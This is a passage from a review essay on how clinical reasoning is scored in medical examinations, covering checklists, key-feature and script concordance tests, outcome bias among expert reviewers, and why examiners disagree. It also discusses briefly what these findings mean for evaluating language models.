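Finally, a candidate's score on one PMP did not predict the score on the next, and candidates got through fewer than three PMPs an hour, too few to make up for this case specificity. Norcini and colleagues calculated that four hours of PMPs would have a reliability of 0.63 to 0.70, compared with 0.85 to 0.88 for four hours of multiple-choice questions. In the board's examinations of 1980 to 1982, which thousands of doctors took each year, adding four and a half to six hours of PMPs to the multiple-choice questions did not raise the overall reliability.

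### Experienced doctors and checklists

Checklists cause the same problem in examinations with live patients. In an OSCE station, an examiner or the actor playing the patient often ticks off what the candidate did, such as asking when the pain began. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) tested whether these scores rise with experience. The participants were 14 clinical clerks (medical students on placement), 14 family practice residents and 14 family physicians. Each conducted two 15-minute psychiatric interviews with actors, and an examiner scored every interview with a yes-or-no checklist of content and a global rating of the process.

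The two scores ranked the groups by experience in opposite orders, with the family physicians highest on the global ratings and lowest on the checklists. Participants also gave a diagnosis two minutes into the interview and another at the end. Accuracy improved in all three groups, with no significant difference between them, so the physicians' diagnoses were not clearly better or worse than the others'. With 14 people in each group, the study could have missed a real difference. The examiners who gave the physicians high global ratings may have recognised better reasoning or responded to an experienced manner.

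Experts may get low checklist scores because they need fewer steps. Chumley (2008), in *What Does an OSCE Checklist Measure?*, argues that they decide early and leave many items undone. Chumley also gives an example of two students who each ask a patient with a headache about nausea and changes in vision. One asks because something in the patient's story suggested migraine, and the other because those questions are part of a routine used with every patient. A physician who watches the interviews can tell the two students apart, but their checklists are identical.

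The way examiners write checklists makes this worse. Chumley notes that because experts vary so much in what they ask, a panel tends to keep the items everybody accepts, and many of these are general questions that require no knowledge of the disease. Nendaz and colleagues' results fit this account, since more than a third of the items that nearly all their internists shared were clarification questions.

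In *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures to capture the characteristics of expertise*, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002) looked for countable signs of expertise that a checklist could credit. They used the same design and group sizes as the 1999 study and classified every utterance in videotaped interviews. Questions made up 76% of the clerks' utterances and 67% of the experts', and the rest included summaries, explanations and expressions of empathy. Only the pattern of summary statements differed significantly between the groups. The researchers concluded that the marks of expertise were too subtle to count and classify, but they still wanted examiners to give credit for summaries and for the order in which a doctor asks questions.

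Global ratings are an alternative to checklists and can be as reliable. In *The risks of thoroughness* (Cunnington, Neville and Norman, 1996), examiners scored 39 students with detailed checklists and another 57 with a single global rating at each of the same eight stations. The examiners giving global ratings did not first fill in a checklist, which could have influenced them. Agreement between raters and consistency between stations were the same for both methods. Both also correlated equally with a multiple-choice test, so the study offers no direct evidence that global ratings measure reasoning better.

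Wood and Pugh challenged the belief that checklists miss growing expertise, pointing out that it rested mainly on two psychiatry stations. They analysed 27 stations from three sittings of an examination for first- to fourth-year internal medicine residents. In 13 stations, checklist scores and ratings rose equally with training. In one, only the ratings rose. The other 13 fitted neither pattern, so the study is better evidence that the 1999 result is unusual among residents than that the two methods are always equivalent.

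The two studies tested doctors at different career stages. Wood and Pugh compared residents with other residents, who are still learning which questions matter and so score higher as they train. In the 1999 study, the lowest checklist scores came from practising physicians, who may have learned which questions they could skip. Neither study followed doctors through both phases, but both results would make sense if checklist scores rise during training and fall with long experience. In that case, checklist scores can rank trainees reasonably well but will underrate experts.

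Other differences between the studies could matter too. Psychiatric interviews may suit checklists less than internal medicine does, and residents taking a real examination have more reason to ask every expected question than physicians who volunteer for research. Checklist quality also matters, since Daniel and colleagues report that OSCE scores are more reliable when examiners choose items based on evidence.

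### Scoring only the decisive steps

Key-feature questions were the field's main answer to the failure of PMPs. A key feature is a critical step in diagnosing or resolving a particular case. Clinical experts agree on two or three for each case, and candidates earn nothing for the rest of the work-up. Licensing examinations in Canada and Australia have used the format.

In an example from Daniel and colleagues, a 48-year-old man comes to an emergency department with a sudden headache, the worst of his life. He has a history of migraine, but this headache feels different. The candidate lists up to three diagnoses, then picks up to seven items from a list of 24 questions and examinations. The candidate should consider bleeding around the brain (subarachnoid haemorrhage), ask about risk factors for it, and examine the nervous system. If these are the three key features, each is worth a third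 of the marks. Asking about nasal congestion earns no marks, even though it might be a sensible routine question.

The limit on choices matters as much as the marking, because most key-feature examinations deduct nothing for wrong answers. Without the limit, a candidate could tick all 24 items and collect every key feature. Examiners can also penalise a dangerous action, or over-ordering where restraint is a key feature. The R-IDEA rubric has a similar limit, since a third finding supporting the leading diagnosis earns no extra points. Such limits would also make it harder for language models to score well by listing everything.

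Key-feature cases are shorter than PMPs, so an examination can include more of them. A high-stakes key-feature examination typically needs four hours and more than 40 cases to reach a reliability of 0.8, while four hours would have covered about 11 of the board's PMPs. Daniel and colleagues also report that key-feature scores correlate with doctors' later performance in practice, which is stronger support than a correlation with another examination.

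The format still shows only part of the reasoning. A candidate who examines the nervous system because the headache suggests a bleed earns the same mark as one who does so routinely for any headache. Agreement between raters is also only poor to moderate when candidates write free-text answers. The biggest problem is that the experts have to agree on which steps are decisive, and in ambiguous cases they often cannot.

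### Scoring a step on which experts disagree

The script concordance test uses disagreement among experts to set its scoring key. It is named after "illness scripts", the organised knowledge of a disease that, in the theory behind the test, comes to a doctor's mind when a patient's symptoms fit. *Script concordance testing* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a 58-year-old woman with two weeks of intermittent vertigo. The candidate is considering benign paroxysmal positional vertigo, an inner-ear disorder, and then learns that the episodes last 30 minutes. They rate how this affects the diagnosis from −2 (almost ruled out) to +2 (almost certain), with 0 for no effect.

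A panel of experienced doctors takes the same test separately, and nobody asks them to reach a consensus. As Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008) explain in *Script Concordance Tests*, the credit for an answer is the number of panellists who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. Suppose that six of ten panellists choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0:

| Answer | Panellists | Calculation | Credit |
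|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0/6 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0/6 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/6 | 0.17 |
| +1 | 6 | 6/6 | 1 |
| +2 | 3 | 3/6 | 0.50 |

An expert whose views were typical of this panel would have a 60% chance of answering +1, a 30% chance of +2 and a 10% chance of 0. The expert's expected credit would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17, or about 0.77 out of 1. A candidate does best by predicting the panel's most popular answer, which may differ from the candidate's own judgement.

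Lubarsky and colleagues recommend at least 15 panellists for high-stakes examinations, and about 25 cases with three questions each. Developers want a moderate spread in the panel's answers. If the panellists all agree, the item works like an ordinary multiple-choice question, and if their answers scatter evenly, the item is probably too ambiguous. After the test, developers typically discard about a quarter of the items. The format covers only one part of reasoning, because the question supplies both the hypothesis and the new finding. Lubarsky and colleagues call it "in a sense, misleading" to describe the test as an evaluation of clinical reasoning.

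The main evidence for the script concordance test is that scores rise with experience. In *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009), medical students averaged 52, residents 71 and specialists 77. *Construct validity of script concordance testing* reports a smaller rise, from 64 among 598 third-year students to 69 among 584 fourth-year students. In a separate comparison, 13 general practitioners averaged 70 and 105 students averaged 65.

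*Analysing clinical reasoning characteristics using a combined methods approach* (Groves, Dick and colleagues, 2013) found that general practitioners scored no better than students on either of two script concordance tests, although only four practitioners took one test and eight took the other. Practitioners did better on a different format, in which participants proposed diagnoses and then chose and weighted the findings that supported them.

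Of 35 students who completed both formats, 20 passed both or failed both and 15 passed only one. Kappa calculated from these results is about 0.14, so a student's result on one test was a poor predictor of their result on the other. Each student had different cases in the two formats, so case specificity could explain some of the mismatch. The pass marks were also provisional, and the tests were short.

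Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) argued in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores* that the scoring itself makes the answer key logically inconsistent. For example, if five of ten experts chose +1, four chose −1 and one chose −2, a candidate would earn 1 for answering +1 (the finding makes the diagnosis more likely), 0.8 for −1 (less likely) and nothing for 0 (no effect). Developers might well discard such a divisive question. But even in the milder example above, a candidate earns credit for answering that the finding has no effect, although nine of the ten experts thought it made the diagnosis more likely.

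Their second objection concerns reliability. Studies of the test had mostly reported coefficient alpha, which reflects how consistently candidates score across the questions, and had generally ignored how much scores would change with a different panel or if candidates retook the test. Since the panel's answers are the scoring key, an unlucky choice of panellists affects every candidate's score.

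The most damaging finding was that candidates could raise their scores without reasoning better, because answers near the middle of the scale earn more credit on average than answers at the ends. Lineberry and colleagues reanalysed one published test and found that candidates could greatly improve their scores by never choosing −2 or +2. A candidate who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most candidates who used the scale properly. Lineberry and colleagues concluded that examiners should not use this kind of scoring.

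Defenders replied that the reanalysed test had a panel of only eight, below the recommended minimum. They tried the same trick, answering 0 to every question, on three published tests with panels of at least 15. It scored between 0.7 and 2.2 standard deviations below the real participants' average, so it no longer beat most people. But on two of the three tests it would still have cleared a pass mark set two standard deviations below that average. The radiation oncology test, on which scores rose clearly from students to specialists, was the most vulnerable. The defenders suggested that 0 should be the panel's most popular answer on fewer than 10% of questions. This would make the trick less effective, but it would leave fewer chances to test whether a candidate can recognise irrelevant information.

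Another group of supporters asked medical students to explain their answers in writing. Of the answers that earned full credit, 99.6% came with reasons that matched the experts', and 99% of the answers that earned no credit rested on faulty reasoning. This is good evidence that those students were not gaming the test, but it doesn't show whether the answer key's logic is sound, because the researchers again used the experts' views as the standard.

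These objections affect how to interpret *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, a 2025 study by McCoy and colleagues. The researchers collected 750 script concordance questions from ten datasets and compared four language models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists).

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.8% |
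| o1-preview | 58.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.4% |

The models matched or beat students on several of the tests but did worse than senior residents and attending physicians. OpenAI's o1-preview, which writes a chain of thought before answering, scored lower than OpenAI's GPT-4o, although o1-preview usually scores higher on medical benchmarks. All four models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

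AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes the models' weak results to overconfidence. That may be right, but the scoring makes it hard to tell how serious the fault was. A model that chooses −2 and +2 too often loses marks even when it gets the direction of the effect right, and a cautious model can gain marks by staying near the middle. Lineberry and colleagues had warned of the same bias against people who readily use the ends of a scale. A better test would report separately how often the models got the direction of an effect wrong and how often they only overstated its strength.

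*ER-Reason* (2025), a benchmark built from real emergency-room notes, also changes the format, with questions that follow a patient through the visit. Each question tests how a model revises its beliefs as new evidence arrives. This is closer to real diagnosis, but Fournier and colleagues advise against linked questions because the answers are no longer independent. The steps in a chain of thought depend on one another too, so a rater must decide whether a sound inference from an earlier mistake deserves credit.

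### Is there a general reasoning skill to score?

Examiners who score reasoning usually hope to measure something that a test of medical knowledge would miss. Many researchers have doubted that this is possible since *Medical Problem Solving*, a 1978 book by Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka, reported that doctors' performance varied from case to case without any clear pattern. That variation would be surprising if performance depended mainly on a general skill. On the strongest version of this view, nobody can score reasoning separately from knowledge of the case.

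PMPs once seemed to be evidence against it. Scores on PMPs and multiple-choice tests usually had a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.5, and researchers took this to mean that PMPs measured something besides knowledge. But unreliable tests correlate weakly even when they measure the same thing. To correct for this, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

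corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Suppose two tests measure exactly the same ability, one with a reliability of 0.9 and the other with a reliability of 0.2. Their observed correlation would be only √(0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.42.

Norcini and colleagues applied the correction to the board's examinations, which used longer and more reliable sets of PMPs than earlier studies had. The corrected correlations between PMP and multiple-choice scores were 0.92, 0.86 and 0.93 in the three years, so the two formats ranked doctors in almost the same way.

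The team also tested whether PMPs helped to predict two outside measures of competence: the rating from each doctor's training director, and whether the doctor belonged to a group with strong or weak training and ratings. PMPs and multiple-choice questions shared 70% to 84% of the examination's explanatory power. PMPs alone accounted for 1% to 13% of it, and multiple-choice questions alone for 8% to 26%.

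These results are strong evidence that the board's PMPs did not measure reasoning separately, but weaker evidence that no separate reasoning skill exists. The board's cases gave candidates the history and examination findings at the start. Norcini and colleagues concede that these cases may have been "glorified MCQs" and that more open-ended simulations could measure something else. Some of the multiple-choice questions also tested more than recall, asking candidates to choose a test or treatment for a patient described at length. The examination explained only 12% to 15% of the variation in the directors' ratings, so either the ratings were poor or they reflected abilities that neither format captured.

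Like the early supporters of PMPs, supporters of script concordance tests take the weak correlation between their test's scores and scores on fact-based examinations as a sign that the test measures more than recall. The history of PMPs is a reason for caution, especially as Lineberry and colleagues argue that the reliability of script concordance tests is still uncertain. Until researchers know how much the choice of panel affects the scores, they cannot properly correct the correlation for unreliability.

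The long-case results showed that some doctors perform better than others across many cases. Either knowing a lot about many diseases or having a general talent for reasoning could produce this pattern.

Examiners have not managed to score reasoning separately from knowledge of the case, but this does not show that there is no general reasoning skill. Chumley proposes separating the two by telling students in advance which conditions they will meet, letting them study the relevant facts, and then scoring only the skill the cases have in common. Her example is counselling one patient who smokes and another who wants to lose weight. She predicts that students' scores on the two cases would then agree more closely, which would suggest that some case specificity comes from gaps in knowledge.

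## Does knowing the outcome change how experts judge the reasoning?

Doctors who review a colleague's work usually know what happened to the patient. In most controlled experiments, knowing the outcome changed how they judged identical care or reasoning, sometimes enough to make the difference between a pass and a fail. One survey of American doctors found almost no effect, and its design suggests ways to limit the problem.

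### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

Outcome bias means judging a decision, or the reasoning behind it, more harshly because it turned out badly. Hindsight bias means overestimating how foreseeable an outcome was after learning it. *Looking back on the London Olympics* (Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) illustrates the difference with a patient who dies after a risky operation. A reviewer with hindsight bias overestimates how foreseeable the death was to the surgeon. A reviewer with outcome bias thinks less of the surgeon or the decision to operate, and may do so even while accepting that the risk was small. Hindsight bias can also lead to a harsh verdict, because the decision looks reckless if the death seems predictable.

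In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) were the first to show under controlled conditions that outcomes affect judgements of decisions directly, and not only through hindsight. Earlier researchers had often asked participants how responsible someone was for a bad result, or left them to guess what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey told participants the probabilities, so the outcome gave them no new information about the risk.

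In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to do a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

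Across all matched cases, decisions that ended well scored 0.70 points higher. The students rated both versions of each case, and many remembered their first rating and repeated it, which probably reduced the difference. The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher on average.

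A later experiment used gambles so that participants wouldn't suspect the decision-maker of knowing more than they did. A man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300, and a fair roulette wheel determined the result. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. Ratings after success and after failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, depending on whether the patient or the physician had made the decision. The difference was still 0.64 standard deviations among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

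### Doctors judging other doctors' care

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested whether specialists resist the bias better than students, since specialists can assess the care for themselves. They took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had injured the patient and wrote a second version of each, changing only the injury, from temporary to a plausible permanent one or the reverse. They randomly divided the original and altered versions into two sets and assigned them to 112 practising anaesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study. The reviewers used their own sense of reasonable practice to rate the care as appropriate, less than appropriate, or impossible to judge.

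In 15 of the 21 pairs, the reviewers judged the care significantly more harshly when the injury was permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points.

A summary of the study by Caplan and colleagues, on a website of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, instead reports that reviewers were about 30% more likely to judge care substandard when the outcome was severe. This is different from an increase of 30 percentage points, and usually smaller. If 40% of reviewers had called the care substandard after a temporary injury, a 30% increase would raise the figure to 52%, while an increase of 30 percentage points would raise it to 70%. The original figures are also for ratings of "appropriate", so some of the drop may have come from reviewers choosing "impossible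 to judge" rather than calling the care substandard.

Every reviewer in that experiment knew of some injury, so the results cannot show whether a severe injury made them too harsh or a mild one made them too lenient. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) sent four cases to 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians, and randomly varied whether each case had a good outcome, a bad outcome or no stated outcome. For three of the cases, the table gives the share of doctors who rated the care as adequate.

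| Case | Intended quality of care | Good outcome | No outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | Good | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Trauma | Below average | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Chest pain | Poor | 24% | 8% | 5% |

In the abdominal pain case, a bad outcome halved the approval rate, while a good outcome made almost no difference. In the chest pain case, a good outcome tripled the approval rate, while a bad one could hardly lower it, because few doctors approved of the care when they knew no outcome. The confidence intervals for the approval rates with a good outcome and with no outcome given overlap slightly, so this is only weak evidence that a good outcome can lead doctors to excuse poor care. *Health Care Quality*, a summary of research on American medical record reviews, offers some support. When physician reviewers disagreed with nurses about a quality problem, one of their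 usual reasons was that the problem had led to no adverse outcome.

The fourth case described excellent care for a patient with a headache, and the outcome did not significantly affect its ratings. Plaum and colleagues suggest that outcome bias may be weaker when the care is excellent. Gupta, Schriger and Tabas (2011) had suggested the same in *The presence of outcome bias in emergency physician retrospective judgments*, after using these cases with American doctors. But this was a single case, and its bad outcome was so rare that doctors gave it a low probability whichever outcome they read.

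The Dutch doctors also showed hindsight bias. In the chest pain case, they put the chance of a bad outcome at 49% on average when they didn't know the outcome, 62% when they knew it was bad and 38% when they knew it was good. Doctors with more years of experience were just as susceptible to outcome bias.

### Looking for faults in the reasoning

These doctors were rating care as a whole. Knowing the outcome might influence raters less when they have to point to particular faults, because each fault should be visible in the text. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) gave 37 physicians eight descriptions of how a doctor had investigated an ambiguous case. The physicians chose from a list the cognitive biases they thought were present, meaning systematic errors of thinking such as settling on a diagnosis too early. The ending implied that the diagnosis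 was correct in half the cases and wrong in the other half.

The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed correct and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They reported individual biases 73% to 125% more often after an apparent error. These physicians should have been good at the task, since Zwaan and colleagues recruited them from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine.

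The physicians' agreement on which biases were present was practically at chance, with kappa for individual biases ranging from 0.000 to 0.044. If the bad ending had helped them notice real faults, they should have tended to notice the same ones. They seem instead to have inferred from the ending that something must have gone wrong, and then to have found different explanations for it.

van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, found the same bias in ordinary grading. Sixty-two Dutch supervisors, nearly all general practitioners, graded a trainee's reasoning in six written cases. In one, the trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a clot in the lung. The patient either recovered on antibiotics or deteriorated because of an undiagnosed clot. On a ten-point scale with a pass mark of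 6, the average grade was 6.26 after good outcomes and 5.25 after bad ones.

The trainee made the same oversight in both versions, so the higher grade was not necessarily fairer. Supervisors who read the good ending may have been too forgiving of a gap in the reasoning.

The bias was hard to see in the supervisors' written comments. About 97% of their points concerned the diagnostic process, and this share was almost the same after good and bad outcomes. But supervisors who knew of a bad outcome criticised the process more often, 2.35 times per case against 1.80. A reader who saw only the comments would have taken them for a judgement of the reasoning. This is a problem for process supervision, because a labeller who has seen a wrong answer could likewise mark more steps as faulty, and the labels would look like ordinary step labels.

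### A survey that found little effect

Researchers at the University of Iowa got a different result when they surveyed doctors about malpractice cases. Relias Media's *Physician surveys could be used in malpractice cases* describes the survey, which used one-page summaries of three closed cases, one active case, and three altered versions of two of the closed cases. In all of them the defendant had missed the diagnosis or failed to refer the patient to a specialist. The researchers sent each version to a separate group of doctors, and 219 of 350 community family physicians replied.

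The physicians judged whether the patient should have been referred. Altering the outcome barely changed their answers, but altering the patient's symptoms and history changed them substantially. Relias Media also compares two of the original cases. Most physicians accepted the care of a patient who had unusual symptoms and died of a heart attack, while 80% faulted the care of a young woman who survived a late diagnosis of appendicitis. This comparison is weaker evidence than the altered cases because the two defendants made different decisions about different patients.

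The wording of the question may be part of the explanation, but it is unlikely to be all of it. *An Alternative Method of Determining Standard of Care* (Graber, Hartz and colleagues, 2005), a follow-up from the same group, distinguishes between asking doctors what they would have done and asking them to rate someone else's care. Doctors can answer the first question from their own habits, without blaming anybody. But that wording would not obviously prevent hindsight bias, since a doctor who knows about the heart attack could easily overestimate how readily they would have suspected one. Graber and colleagues also describe the earlier result as covering ratings of care, which the outcome affected much less than the defendant's management did.

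The questionnaires also quoted expert witnesses from both sides. Baron and Hershey had suggested that a bad outcome draws attention to the arguments against a decision, such as the risk of death in surgery, but they found only partial support for this. Participants gave more weight to arguments that fitted the outcome when a physician had chosen surgery, but not when the patient had. If outcomes do shift attention in this way, reading both sides' arguments could counteract the effect. The Iowa study did not test this because every version of the questionnaire included the quotations.

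The Iowa researchers altered the outcome of at most two cases, while Caplan and colleagues altered 21 and found no significant effect in six. The Iowa cases may have resembled those six. The Iowa result is good evidence that outcome bias varies with the case, and perhaps with the question, but it does not outweigh the experiments that found a large effect across many cases.

### When the outcome is fair evidence

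Reviewers are sometimes right to consider the outcome. Baron and Hershey point out that reviewers often do not know everything the decision-maker knew, and the outcome can help them infer it. If a patient bleeds to death after an operation, the surgeon may have ignored a warning sign that was never recorded. The outcome is irrelevant to judging the decision only when the reviewer has all the relevant information the decision-maker had.

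The Dutch record review described earlier gives a rough idea of how much an outcome should count. Reviewers found a reasoning fault in 66% of all records, 82% of those with a diagnostic error and 63% of those without one. Someone who has not read a record should therefore be moderately more suspicious of the reasoning after learning that the diagnosis was wrong, but only slightly less suspicious after learning that it was right. These figures may overstate the connection between faulty reasoning and diagnostic error, because the same reviewers judged both, and knowing about an error may have led them to find more faults.

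A rater who has read the full reasoning learns less from the outcome, although it may still reveal something the rater missed. How much it reveals depends on the subject. In a mathematics problem with a known answer, a wrong final answer proves that at least one step is wrong, so the rater has good reason to check the steps again. But a wrong diagnosis, such as the missed pneumonia in the Dutch hospital, doesn't prove that any step in the reasoning was wrong.

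The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?* argues that judging by results is sometimes the best way to improve performance. But where the judge has strong prior knowledge, or cannot rely on repeated trial and error, it recommends asking whether the person chose the option with the highest expected value at the time. Both conditions often hold when experts review a medical decision.

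### Hiding the outcome from raters

The most direct remedy is blinding, which means withholding the outcome until the rater has given a verdict. Milder remedies have done poorly. Van Sassen and colleagues cite earlier research in which warning reviewers about the bias did not work. In their own study, supervisors graded each trainee again after writing feedback, and the gap between grades for good and bad outcomes stayed the same.

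Doctors who aren't told the outcome can still recognise bad care. Graber and colleagues sent Iowa physicians the record of a 35-year-old woman with severe abdominal pain, whose doctor had diagnosed gastroenteritis and constipation. The record stopped a few hours before she died of a perforated ulcer. Sixteen of 18 community physicians and all 16 academic physicians rated the care as below standard. However, the physicians could probably guess that the case had ended badly, because they knew that the researchers were testing a method for malpractice cases and the record described her deterioration.

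Hiding the outcome from raters removes a part of the case that they find relatively easy to judge. In *Peer review of the quality of care*, geriatricians and nurse practitioners reviewed the same medical records. Five of their outcome measures had a reliability above 0.40, but none of their process measures did. Hiding the outcome also removes a shared source of error, but raters will still disagree about the reasoning. Their agreement could even fall if knowing the outcome had been pushing them all towards the same verdict.

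Van Sassen and colleagues argue against withholding the outcome from supervisors in daily practice, because bad outcomes prompt more detailed criticism from which trainees can learn. Their data support only part of this. Supervisors made more criticisms after a bad outcome, but the proportion that were specific did not change significantly. The researchers also suggest separating the grade from the written feedback. For example, an examiner could fix the grade before learning the outcome and write comments afterward, so that the outcome informs the comments but not the grade.

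Blinding also depends on which cases reviewers see. Plaum and colleagues note that hospitals are more likely to investigate cases that ended badly, and they recommend reviewing cases whatever their outcome. If every case ended badly, a reviewer knows the outcome before reading any of them. The same would be true of a labeller who received only model solutions with wrong answers. Even with a balanced set, an expert may work out the answer independently and then judge the steps by whether they lead to it.

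## Why do trained examiners judge the same performance differently?

Reviewers with identical information about a case still often disagree about the quality of the care. In *Variation in Expert Opinion in Medical Malpractice Review* (1996), Posner, Caplan and Cheney had 30 anaesthesiologists review 103 malpractice claims, with two of them judging each claim independently. The researchers removed the known sources of bias or held them constant. The two reviewers agreed on 62% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.37.

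An earlier study of the same specialty, *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), had 42 anaesthesiologists review 48 reports of mishaps. They agreed significantly more than chance would produce (p < 0.0001). The low p-value means only that the agreement was probably not a fluke. With that many reviews, even a kappa of 0.37 would be highly significant. More usefully, the study found that the reviewers' type of practice, years in practice and experience of reviewing mishaps had no apparent influence on agreement.

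The way examiners form judgements might explain their disagreements if their careers do not. Researchers use the term "rater cognition" for how raters observe a performance, interpret it and turn that interpretation into a score.

### Different standards of comparison

In *Opening the black box of clinical skills assessment via observation*, Kogan, Conforti and colleagues (2011) asked 44 doctors who taught in American internal medicine residencies to rate the same six encounters, four on video and two live. Residents and actors followed scripts that made the resident's performance unsatisfactory, satisfactory or superior. After each encounter, the doctors filled in a mini-CEX form with nine-point scales, and an interviewer asked how they had reached their scores.

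Many teachers compared the resident with themselves. Others compared the resident with residents at the same stage of training, with practising doctors, or with the care the patient needed, and some could describe only a gut feeling. Many switched between standards during a single encounter. Few used a published framework for the skill they were judging. An examiner's own practice is a poor standard because doctors' skills vary. For example, a doctor who seldom writes down alternative diagnoses may not notice when a resident leaves them out.

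Examiners who think equally well of a performance can still give it different scores. One might give a beginner a 4, the lowest satisfactory score, because the work is normal for that stage. Another might give a 3 because the work would not be good enough for independent practice. The teachers also combined their ratings of separate skills differently. Some averaged them, while others would not let a strength make up for a serious weakness. If two examiners both gave a resident 8 for manner with patients and 2 for clinical judgement, the one who averaged would give an overall score of 5, which is satisfactory, and the other would give 2, which is not. One teacher gave every satisfactory resident a 6 to avoid arguing about why the score was not higher.

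These interviews are good evidence that experienced examiners use different standards, since 39 of the 44 teachers had used the mini-CEX in the previous year. The interviews do not measure how much of the variation in scores each difference causes.

Examiners also differ in which parts of a performance they consider. In *Workplace-based assessment*, between 82% and 100% of raters judging two videotaped consultations considered the doctor's relationship with the patient. The share who considered how the doctor handled the medical problem, where reasoning matters most, ranged from 19% to 94%, depending on the video, the raters' experience and the stage of the task.

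### Inference beyond what the examiner saw

The teachers in Kogan and colleagues' study often inferred a resident's feelings, motives or knowledge from small details of behaviour. In one video, a resident stood with folded arms while telling a patient that she had cancer. One teacher concluded that he wanted to get the conversation over with and did not see her distress as his problem. Another attributed his unease to inexperience and expected him to do better next time. In a different video, a resident discussed condoms with a man who had painful urination. One teacher thought the resident seemed very comfortable, and another thought he was embarrassed.

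Many of the teachers did not realise they were making inferences. After the live encounters, they met the resident to give feedback and could have asked what the resident had been thinking, but they seldom tested their assumptions.

Examiners have to infer a candidate's reasoning, because they see only what the candidate says, writes or does. Chumley's two students, for example, asked a patient with a headache the same questions for different reasons. An examiner who assumes that the questions reflect a hypothesis will think better of the student than one who assumes the questions are routine.

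### The previous candidate

A performance looks worse to examiners after a good one and better after a poor one. Researchers tested this contrast effect in a randomised online experiment with 41 senior physicians from England and Wales, all experienced with the mini-CEX. About half watched and scored three good performances by first-year doctors, and the rest scored three poor ones. They all then scored the same three borderline performances on a six-point scale, where 3 meant borderline.

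| Scores for the borderline performances | After three good performances | After three poor performances |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Share of failing scores | 55% | 24% |
| Share of passing scores | 8% | 40% |

This is among the strongest findings about rater cognition, because both groups scored identical videos and were randomly assigned to see good or poor candidates first. But the effect is probably smaller in an ordinary examination, since three good or three poor candidates in a row is an extreme sequence. *Seeing the 'black box' differently* (Gingerich, Kogan and colleagues, 2014) cites a follow-up study suggesting that the effect occurs at other levels of performance and that examiners may be unaware of it.

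### Halo effects and first impressions

A halo effect occurs when an examiner's general impression, or an impression of one skill, influences the ratings of other skills. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* explains that this makes ratings more alike than they should be. For example, an examiner might give a student who speaks well too much credit for logic.

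*Variability and dimensionality of students’ and supervisors’ mini-CEX scores* reports that scores for six skills, including ones as different as counselling and organisation, correlated so strongly that a statistical analysis found only one underlying factor. This is the pattern a halo effect would produce, but it is weak evidence of one, since students who are good at one skill may really be good at the others. The students' ratings of themselves also reduced to one factor, so the form may lead people to give similar marks.

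Examiners can score two skills separately when a student is clearly better at one than the other. In *A randomised trial of the influence of racial stereotype bias* (Yeates, Woolf and colleagues, 2017), 159 British examiners scored scripted videos of students explaining diabetes to a patient. For a script with good knowledge and poor communication, they gave average scores of 5.6 out of 7 for knowledge and 2.5 for communication. For a script with poor knowledge and good communication, the averages were 3.0 and 5.7. The researchers designed the scripts to contrast the two skills sharply, so a halo effect could still influence scores in less clear-cut cases.

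First impressions seem to matter less than examiners might fear. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings* describes an experiment in which 23 raters recorded a first impression of each performance and scored it afterwards. The impressions and scores correlated moderately, but accurate first impressions would also produce that correlation. In a second experiment, raters changed their minds when a performance improved or got worse.

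Advance information about a resident also had little effect in *Does learner handover bias ratings, entrustment decisions, and feedback*. Raters received a positive report, a negative report or no report before watching five videos, and the three groups' average ratings did not differ significantly. Ratings differed significantly on only one video, where raters who had read the negative report unexpectedly scored the resident higher than raters who had read no report (6.25 versus 5.46 out of 9). With 19 raters in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest bias.

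### Hawks and doves

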